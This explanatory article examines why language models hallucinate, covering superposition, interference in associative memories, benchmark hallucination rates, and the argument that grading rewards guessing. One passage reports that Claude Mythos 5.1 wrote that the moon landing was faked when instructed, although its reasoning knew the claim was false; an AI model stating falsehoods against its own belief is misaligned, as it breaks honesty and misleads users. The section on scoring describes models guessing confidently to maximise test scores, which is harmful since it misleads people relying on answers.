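# Why language models hallucinate, and whether neurons shared across tasks are to blame

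## What hallucination is and how a language model produces a fact

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It answers a question piece by piece, and the answer is usually fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible statement that is false or unsupported but that the model presents as true. Samaa TV reports that OpenAI defines hallucinations slightly more narrowly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In OpenAI's example, its researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers.

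"Hallucination" covers several failures. A model may state a false fact from memory, such as a wrong date or a citation to a paper that nobody wrote. It may also misreport a text that the user supplied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls this "input hallucination" and includes misreported files, tool outputs and earlier messages. The definition needs the word "unsupported" here because a summary can add a true claim that does not appear in the document. Finally, a model may answer a question about something that does not exist, for example by giving a population for an invented town. There is no true number to recall, and the only good reply is that no such town is on record.

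The dispute over shared neurons is mainly about false facts from memory and answers about things that do not exist. In both cases the prompt does not supply the answer, so it has to come from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Misreporting a document is a different problem, largely a failure to copy text correctly.

False statements made on instruction are a separate problem. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. The model would write that the moon landing was faked when the developer's instructions called for it. Its reasoning text had already identified the claim as false, so the right fact was available.

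### From question to token

When a language model is asked "In which country is Milan?", software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. At this point the vector for "Milan" is the same in every sentence, whether the word refers to the Italian city, a village in Ohio, or the novelist Milan Kundera.

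The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For every token, the network computes a weight for each earlier token and adds in their contents in proportion to those weights. At the position of "Milan", attention can bring in the information that the answer should be a country. At the end of the question, where the answer must begin, attention can bring in the information about Milan that earlier layers have built up.

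The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately, and this is where the neurons are. Each neuron compares the incoming vector x with its own input weights k, turns the result into a single number, its activation a, and adds that multiple of its own output vector v:

a_i = φ(k_i · x + b_i)

output = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

The function φ is simple and nonlinear. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Many current models use a slightly more complex gated version. In the simplest case, one neuron would respond to "Milan, the city" and its output vector would point towards "Italy". Real networks seem to spread most facts over many neurons, and how they do so is part of the dispute.

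Both parts add their outputs to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, instead of overwriting what came before. The vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. All of these contributions, whatever their purpose, are stored in the same few thousand numbers.

After the last layer the network compares the final vector with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score z. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

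p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), with the sum running over all tokens s

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 9 for "Italy", 6 for "Switzerland" and 5 for "France". The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. A sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. Many applications further increase the probability of the most likely token before sampling.

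A wrong answer can arise at nearly every step. The training text may have omitted the fact or stated it wrongly. The early layers may identify the wrong Milan. The feed-forward neurons may store the link to Italy only weakly. Unrelated contributions to the running sum may also change the scores. For example, one that added 3.5 to the score of "Switzerland" would raise that answer to about 62% and leave "Italy" with 38%. Even if all these steps go well, the sampler in the example will name the wrong country about one time in sixteen.

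The softmax also cannot return nothing. For a village that hardly appears in the training text, the three scores might be 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6, which become 40%, 33% and 27%. The sampler still outputs a country, and the text doesn't show that this country was less probable than "Italy" was at 94%. A model can decline only if the tokens that open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I don't know", score high enough to be sampled instead of a country.

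### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is one unit of the feed-forward network and has one activation for each token. A feature is a property of the input or of the intended output that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why training on next-token prediction should produce such directions. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge comes in many phrasings and languages, and a network that maps them all to one direction will predict what follows better than one that handles each phrasing separately.

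Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded most strongly when the bridge was the subject, both in images and in text in several languages. When the researchers forced the direction's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that one over-active direction is enough to produce a fluent false statement, but it isn't evidence that directions become over-active by accident in ordinary use.

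A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. They trained very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two. This caused interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active as well. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise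 to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are different, though people often treat them as the same thing, and the difference matters a good deal for whether shared neurons are to blame for hallucination. Suppose there are two neurons and two features, A and B. When A is present, the neurons' activations are 2 and 1. When B is present, they are 1 and 2, and when both are present, the activations add up. Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features, but a later layer can still recover each feature exactly. Twice the first activation minus the second, divided by three, gives the amount of A, and swapping the two activations in that formula gives the amount of B. If the same two neurons also represent a third feature, C, no linear formula can separate A, B and C in every combination, because two activations can't determine three unknowns. Only this second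 arrangement is superposition, and only here is interference between features unavoidable for a linear readout, although a nonlinear step such as ReLU can filter out some of it when few features are active at once.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer is using the wrong concepts. One that responds to Milan, Turin and risotto recipes may be tracking northern Italy. Superposition can also occur without neurons. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, typically because an activation function acts on each one separately. The running sum has no such coordinates, but it can still hold more features than it has dimensions. So the number of polysemantic neurons does not measure how much interference there is in a model.

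### Confidence and the two stages of training

A model's answers come with a confidence, either stated in words ("I am 80% sure") or implied by its softmax probabilities. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. If 80 are right, the model is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

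A well-calibrated model can still give mostly false answers. If a model assigns each of 100 answers a 30% probability of being correct and 30 of them are correct, it is perfectly calibrated. But if its text leaves out the probabilities, the reader sees 70 false statements that sound confident. How well real models are calibrated has to be measured, and the result depends partly on the stage of training.

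Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. After "In which country is Milan?" a base model might well produce "Italy", but it might also produce another quiz question, because many web pages contain lists of them. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Anthropic describes this stage as further training meant to align the model's behaviour with a written statement of values. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to make its models reason at length before they answer.

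Pretraining and post-training can go wrong in different ways. A model must store most of what it can recall about Milan in its weights during pretraining. Post-training can change how readily the model answers, or whether it declines, without adding any facts about Milan.

### How often current models hallucinate

No single number measures hallucination, and the published numbers are easy to misread. The most useful maintained benchmark is probably *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. In version 1.1, of October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before.

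Artificial Analysis reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer doesn't change the score. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%. The table compares both with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis scored on the older, easier question set in April 2026. The table's shares of wrong answers, and most of its other entries, are calculated from the published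 figures and are approximate because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 (older version) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also made four to five times as many false statements. Most of the difference comes from what the two models did when they didn't know the answer. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it could not answer.

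Even so, scores on the test have risen quickly. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, the best net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the older version.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public part of the same benchmark and reported a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, which has identical weights, a score of 43 that month. The test conditions differed, since Anthropic ran the version with fewer safeguards, while the public version passes some requests to another model. The 14-point gap is still a good reason to compare models only within one set of results. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net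 score barely changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It records whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates should be far above those in everyday use.

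The percentages in circulation come from OpenAI's launch post. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, the post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, then the original figures again. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed even the number of test items in its internal hallucination benchmark. It is unclear whether the percentages come from the flagged conversations. They support little more than the claim that Astra makes fewer errors than Sol on a test OpenAI chose.

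### Four accounts of the cause

According to the interference account, features and stored facts overlap in the network's neurons and directions, and this overlap corrupts what later layers read out. A rival account is that models hallucinate because training and scoring reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know". On the limited-memory account, the network's parameters cannot hold all the facts in its training text, so some facts are missing or blurred, which causes errors. The last account is that an internal mechanism for deciding whether to answer fails to hold back an answer about an unfamiliar subject.

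These accounts can all be true of a single wrong answer. A model short of memory might have to use the same neurons for two obscure villages, and interference could then make it harder to retrieve which country each is in. The model could name a country anyway, because training has rewarded it for guessing and its internal check wrongly classified one village as a place the model had plenty of data on.

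## The view that shared neurons cause false outputs

According to the interference account, a network can represent more features if it lets them overlap, but the overlap causes some false readings. Training produces this overlap anyway because it only lowers the average error. If the same thing happens in large language models, some of their false statements are a side effect of overlap that makes the models better overall.

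### Why packing features together lowers the loss

The small networks of Elhage and colleagues show this trade at its simplest. The input x is a list of artificial features. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the original list from it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends in each of those directions. The bias b adds an adjustable constant for each feature, and the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training lowers the loss, which is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

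Suppose the network has one dimension for two equally important features. It can represent the first and ignore the second, or it can represent both with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means the first feature, a negative h means the second, and the ReLU sets the other feature's output to zero. The network recovers either feature perfectly if only that feature is active. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

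Which arrangement is better depends on p, the probability that a feature is active. Ignoring the second feature gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4, even when the bias supplies that feature's average value. Sharing the dimension gives an average loss of p²/3, because it causes errors only when both features are active. At p = 5%, the losses are about 0.016 for ignoring the feature and 0.0008 for sharing, a nearly twentyfold difference. When both features are always active, the loss from sharing is four times higher. Elhage and colleagues made the same comparison and found that the best arrangement switches abruptly as features become rarer. They also showed that the ReLU is essential, since a purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

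Individual facts are rare in a language model's training text. Almost no passage is about any particular village, for example, so a network benefits greatly from giving the village a direction that overlaps with other directions.

The bias makes tighter packing possible. In one of the solutions that Elhage and colleagues found for five features in two dimensions, the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, labelled A to E in order. When A is fully active and the others are inactive, the outputs for its neighbours B and E are each 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. Those for C and D would be −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A bias of −0.31 reduces B and E to zero as well. It also lowers A's output to 0.69, which the network can correct with larger weights. However, any feature active at less than about 0.31 is now lost too.

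The filter fails when several features are active together. If A and C are both fully active, B receives 0.31 from each, for a total of 0.62, which is too large for the bias to remove. A and C point largely away from each other, so their readings drop to 0.19 and the bias removes them. The network therefore outputs B, which is absent, and misses A and C, which are present. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, A and C are both active in one input out of 400, so preventing the mistake would barely reduce the training loss. The trained networks used a milder bias, but the example shows how a filter that works on nearly every input can produce a false reading on a rare combination.

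### Two kinds of interference

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish two problems that overlapping features create, and credit the distinction to an earlier glossary by Nanda. In alternating interference, only one of two features is present and the network must avoid registering the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network must register each at its proper strength.

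Suppose features A and B are either present or absent, and their directions overlap by 0.3. The reading for A is 1 when only A is present, 0.3 when only B is present, and 1.3 when both are. Alternating interference, where only one feature is present at a time, is easy to handle because any threshold between 0.3 and 1 distinguishes A from B. Simultaneous interference, where both are present at once, is harder because the network has to treat 1 and 1.3 as the same and 0.3 as different. A ReLU that removes the 0.3 still gives different outputs for 1 and 1.3.

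When two rare, independent features are each active with probability p, the chance of alternating interference (only one is active) and the benefit of representing a feature both grow in proportion to p. The chance of simultaneous interference (both are active) grows with p². According to Gurnee and colleagues, the harm from simultaneous interference therefore largely determines whether features overlap. In toy networks, features that tend to occur together are kept separate, while others can overlap.

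This makes false answers to simple questions harder to explain by interference. "In which country is Milan?" names one city, and cities that never appear together can only cause alternating interference, which is easy to handle. But when the answer begins, the running sum also holds information about the kind of answer required, the language, the format and the earlier text. Harmful interference should therefore be more common in long prompts that mention several similar subjects than in short questions about one.

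### Interference in the weights

Overlap between features also creates unwanted connections from one layer to the next. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. A layer's actual weights link the shared dimensions, so to find how strongly one feature drives another, a researcher has to trace the path from the first feature's direction, through the weights, to the second feature's direction. In the pentagon, this calculation gives A a connection of 1 to its own output and 0.31 to B's. The second connection serves no purpose and exists only because the directions overlap.

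Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as "essentially noise", because they raise the loss or at best leave it unchanged. One of their tests removes a connection and measures how the loss changes. They also trained two small networks that differed only in their random seed, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex pair of networks, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and unwanted connections overlapped in size, so deleting small weights would not be enough to remove the noise. Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it.

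If large models have such connections, the errors from interference may not look random to a user. An accidental link from Milan to Switzerland would make the same wrong answer more likely whenever Milan came up. A second model trained from different random starting weights should have different accidental links and make different mistakes. When several independently trained models give the same false answer, a common cause such as an error in the training text is more likely than interference.

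Both groups connect interference with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a network with superposition, an attacker can nudge many irrelevant features at once so that their small leaks all push one reading in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues limited such attacks to a tenth of the average input's size and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. This is the most direct evidence in their toy networks that interference leads to wrong outputs. But an attacker searches for the most damaging combination of leaks, and people don't choose ordinary questions that way. Elhage and colleagues were also hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

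### Facts in a shared store

The features in these networks are properties of an input. A fact is a link between a question and an answer, and the usual model for storing many such links in the same weights is an associative memory. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed one that consists of a single matrix. Each fact has a key k, a vector for the question ("Milan, country"), and an answer vector u ("Italy"). The matrix is the sum of one term for each of the N facts:

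W = u_1 k_1ᵀ + u_2 k_2ᵀ + … + u_N k_Nᵀ

To recall a fact, the network multiplies W by its key. If all keys have length 1, the result for fact q is:

W k_q = u_q + Σ (k_i · k_q) u_i, with the sum running over all other facts i

The first term is the correct answer. The remaining terms are interference from the other stored facts, each of which adds its own answer in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the key in the question. The network then compares the result with each possible answer vector and picks the one with the highest score. No fact has its own location, since every entry of W contains a contribution from all N facts.

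Keys at right angles would remove the interference, but a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 of them. Random keys allow many more facts but overlap slightly. In 1,000 dimensions, the overlap between two random keys is typically about 0.03, positive or negative. One overlap that small is harmless, but the interference from thousands of them adds up.

Consider a store with 1,000 dimensions, random keys of length 1, and 100 possible answers at right angles to each other, with the N facts shared evenly among the answers. For any question, the correct answer starts with a score of 1 and each of the 99 others with 0. Each answer also collects noise from the roughly N/100 other facts that have that answer. One overlap has a variance of 1/1,000, so the noise on each answer has a variance of N/(100 × 1,000). The store makes an error when the noise lifts any of the 99 wrong answers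 above the right one. Treating the noise as normally distributed gives these error rates:

| Facts stored | Noise variance | Typical size of the noise | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 92% |

Doubling the number of facts from 5,000 to 10,000 makes errors about seven times as common. Widening the store from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions lowers the error rate for 20,000 facts from 60% to 27%. Even with 100,000 facts, the store is wrong less often than random guessing among 100 answers, which would be wrong 99% of the time.

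Much of this noise comes from the shared answers. With 20,000 facts, 200 of them push on "Italy" at full strength, another 200 on "France", and so on. If each fact had its own random answer vector, most of a fact's leak would point in directions that hardly affect any competing answer, and the error rate would fall below 1% by the same approximation. More generally, Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts a matrix can hold grows roughly with d², the number of its weights, when every fact has a different answer, but may grow only with the width d when facts share answers.

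The example also uses a crude storage rule. Adding up the terms is equivalent to a single step of training, and further training can adjust the weights so that many leaks cancel. If the keys are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as facts, some matrix returns every answer exactly, even if the keys overlap heavily. The percentages in the table are therefore not estimates of any real model's error rate.

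A nonlinear layer can suppress interference further. Nichani and colleagues construct a store in a feed-forward network with one layer of neurons, where each leak depends on a power of the overlap between keys instead of the overlap itself. With a power of three, a random overlap of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.00003, while an overlap of 0.8 only drops to 0.51. So nonlinearity can remove the background noise from thousands of unrelated facts but leaves much of the interference between close neighbours.

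Close neighbours matter more than the table suggests, because the keys in a real network are not random. The keys for two villages with similar names in the same region may overlap by 0.8. In the store with 5,000 facts, if one such neighbour has a different answer, that answer starts with a score of 0.8, against 1 for the correct answer. This wrong answer alone then outscores the correct one about 26% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 4% for the store. If the neighbour has the same answer, it raises the correct score to 1.8 and makes an error almost impossible. Overlap between keys is therefore harmful only when similar questions have different answers. Otherwise it helps, and it may even let the store answer correctly for a village it never stored.

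Nichani and colleagues also trained their stores and measured how many facts each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The number grew about as fast as the theory predicts, apart from logarithmic factors. In small one-layer transformers, which combine attention with a feed-forward network, it grew in proportion to the total number of weights. The transformers could hold facts in either part, and extra weights in one could make up for fewer in the other. These results show that a network can hold facts in heavily shared weights and still recall nearly all of them. Nichani and colleagues do not establish whether large models store facts in the same way.

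Nichani and colleagues also proved that a simplified transformer passes through a stage of training in which its output depends on the kind of fact requested but not on the subject. When asked for the capital of France, it names the capital of a random country. They call this a hallucination, but it does not support the interference account. In that proof, all tokens have vectors at right angles, so there is no overlap between them to cause the error. The network has not yet learned the links between subjects and answers. Experiments with random, overlapping vectors showed a similar stage. A plausible wrong answer of the right type is therefore not, by itself, a sign of interference.

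### Spurious memories

Interference makes the matrix store return one stored answer instead of another. Other associative memories can also return something that nobody stored. They recall a pattern gradually, starting from a partial or noisy version and moving downhill on a surface, called the energy, until they reach the bottom of a valley. Each stored pattern should have its own valley. In the classical Hopfield model, the best-known memory of this kind, extra valleys called spurious memories begin to appear once the model holds more patterns than its capacity allows.

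*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an energy surface on which extra valleys form even when the store is far from full. Each stored pattern affects only the area within a fixed distance of it. Where the areas of several patterns overlap, a new valley can form at the average of those patterns. Suppose two patterns lie at positions 0 and 1.5 on a line, and each affects points up to 1 away. Both keep their valleys, and a third appears at 0.75. Recall that starts near 0.75 will return a well-formed memory that was never stored.

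Hoover and colleagues tried this with 40 small photographs, each compressed to 256 numbers. The store could still return all 40, but it also returned plausible new images, though many were blurry. They see "potential parallels" between these images and the hallucinations of language models. The two are alike in that the output looks like something from memory but matches nothing in it.

This is still only an analogy. The effect depends on the energy surface that Hoover and colleagues designed. On the more common surface, whose recall step matches the softmax in transformer attention, a blended memory forms only when the valleys of the original patterns merge and disappear. A language model also has to output a token, and the average of "Italy" and "France" isn't the name of a third country. Blending is more plausible in long answers. The wrong dissertation titles that a chatbot gave for Adam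 Kalai could be mixtures of real titles, but a model that had learned only the usual form of such titles could also have produced them.

Elhage and colleagues found another kind of merging in their toy networks. When two features tend to occur together and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum and discards their difference. It can then represent that one of the two is present, but not which one. A language model that did this to two researchers from the same laboratory might attribute one's work to the other. Reading the stored information more carefully could not prevent the error, because the model would not have stored what distinguishes the two researchers.

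### Three versions of the hypothesis

"Shared neurons cause hallucination" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

According to the most literal version of this view, neurons that serve several tasks cause false outputs. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When it is active, they write, the model gets "mixed signals" about which phrase is present. But they also explain why this may not matter. A model could have 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text hardly ever occur together, and the running sum already contains information about which one is present, so later layers can tell which feature each neuron is responding to. They also found that the sum of three shared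 neurons' activations separated "social security" from other phrases almost perfectly. The hypothesis is therefore weakest when the tasks that share neurons are unrelated.

In a more careful version of this view, false outputs come from features in superposition, specifically from overlapping directions that are active together. This version applies to the running sum as well as to neurons. Elhage et al. and Olah et al. describe the mechanism, but they link it to adversarial examples. Hoover et al. make an explicit comparison with hallucination, but for a different kind of memory. It is unclear who first proposed that superposition causes language models to hallucinate.

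The remaining version concerns the order of training. Learning a new fact changes weights that also hold old ones, which may make the network worse at recalling the old facts. In the matrix store, suppose that later training adds a village's neighbour, whose key overlaps with the village's by 0.8, and repeats it until its term has a weight of 1.5. The neighbour's answer then scores 1.2 on a question about the village, higher than the correct answer, which still scores 1. This can happen even when the store is not full. Nichani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gaurav Ghosal, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Aditi Raghunathan, which found that fine-tuning on lesser-known facts may hurt a model's performance. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

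The versions also suggest different remedies. A wider network should help if superposition causes the false outputs. If the cause is overwriting, mixing old facts into the later training should help at any width.

### What the account predicts

If interference causes false outputs, a false answer should tend to be the correct answer to a similar question, because facts with the most similar keys interfere most. Errors should become more common as facts with different answers overlap more, even if the number of facts stays the same, and less common in a wider network that stores the same facts.

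Only the prediction about overlap clearly separates the interference account from its rivals. If models hallucinate because their memory is too small, a wider network should also make fewer errors. A model that has lost the details of a village but retained its region might well give the country of a neighbouring village, even without interference between the two. A useful experiment has to vary the overlap while holding constant the network's size, the number of facts and the amount of training, preferably in a network with more capacity than the facts need. It should also count the facts that overlap makes easier to recall, since a model might gain more correct answers than it loses.

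The account's main weakness is that noise explains why an answer is false but not why the model presents it as true. In the worked example, the network could in principle produce well-calibrated probabilities by dividing each score by the variance of the noise before applying the softmax. With 20,000 facts, its average confidence in the answer it picks would then be about 40%, the same as its accuracy.

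When the store is lightly loaded, individual errors also tend to have lower scores. With 5,000 facts, the winning score averages about 1 when the answer is correct and roughly two thirds of that when it is wrong. For an invented town, which has no stored answer, the highest of the 100 scores averages about 0.56. Declining to answer whenever the highest score is below 0.75 would stop about 96% of answers about invented towns, but it would also withhold about 13% of answers about real ones.

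This signal weakens as more facts are stored. With 100,000 facts, the highest score averages about 2.5 whether the town is real or invented, so no such threshold can separate the two. Heavy interference could therefore explain why a model cannot distinguish its guesses from its other answers. It would not explain why the model assigns a high probability to all of them, because a network in that state could assign every answer a low probability.

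## The view that training and scoring reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that would apply even to a model with no shared neurons. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, and some facts occur too rarely in that text for any model to learn them. A model that imitates the text well still produces statements of the same kind, many of them false. Post-training could teach it to decline to answer instead, but most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to build a model that guesses. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

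### Generating a true statement and recognising one

The argument about pretraining compares generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is true, a task Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in the judging task are true and occur with the same frequencies as in the training text. The other half are chosen at random from all plausible falsehoods.

A base model can do the judging task without further training because it already assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

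error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and the misclassification rate is the share of judgments it gets wrong in the judging task. The last term, δ, corrects for a poor match between the model and its training text.

Suppose the training text never gives a certain woman's birthday, and the model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half of the judging task, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Doubling that rate and subtracting |V|/|E|, which is about 0.3%, and δ, which is zero, shows that the model's error rate must be at least 99.7%. Its actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

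Einstein's birthday appears in the text many times, so the model might give the right date a probability of 99%. It then accepts that date, rejects the others and makes no mistakes on the judging task. The bound drops to just below zero, but it is only a minimum, and the model still names a wrong date 1% of the time.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the judging task. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the task, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The argument is less direct for true statements that the model rejects. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the judging task. A model that imitates the text well also generates low-probability statements about 30% of the time. Nearly all of these must be errors, because there are only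 |V| true statements and each low-probability one has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

This step works only if the model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the text, and δ measures how far it departs from that. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training loss, and training would probably have made that change already. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. It compares the model with its training text and doesn't measure whether the model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

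The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements, which favours the model because real text contains many. The bound is useful only when false statements greatly outnumber true ones. A true-or-false question has one of each, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of true to false statements, is 1 and cancels the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

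The proof doesn't require a transformer or even a neural network, so hallucination can occur without interference. Interference could still add to it, because the bound depends on how often the model misjudges statements, whatever the reason. Kalai and colleagues list a poor model as one reason, alongside missing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contains all the necessary information, but the model receives tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, correctly answered 1. A network that confuses two villages because their keys overlap would be a poor model in the same sense.

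### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts. No pattern in the text helps to predict one person's birthday from another's, so a model has to guess any birthday it hasn't seen. Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already analysed such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where they proved that a calibrated base model will hallucinate at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The later work calls this share the singleton rate.

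The facts that appear once matter, even though the model has seen them, because they serve as an estimate of how many facts it has not seen. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that person's birthday. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will likewise concern a birthday that the model has never seen.

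For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. The correction that depends on N can be large. With a singleton rate of 20% and a million examples, it subtracts about 12 percentage points, and the bound is about 8%. With 100 million examples, it subtracts 1.5 points, and the bound is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate, so for large N the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can reach.

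The 2023 theorem did not cover questions or abstentions. Adding them shows that a base model would not learn when to say "I don't know" just from seeing enough examples in its training text. A base model that matches its text will abstain about as often as the text does, but the people who wrote the text abstained when they themselves did not know the answer, and they lacked different knowledge than the model does.

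The bound fits some of what people observe. Country capitals appear often in text, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. References to books and articles fit less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear several times, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The bound permits this because it sets only a minimum rate of hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This does not settle why the errors occur, and interference and limited memory are both possible causes.

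### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The interference account does not easily explain why a model gives an answer in which it has little confidence. Grading could explain it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Even a birthday picked at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, so a model maximizes its expected score by always answering.

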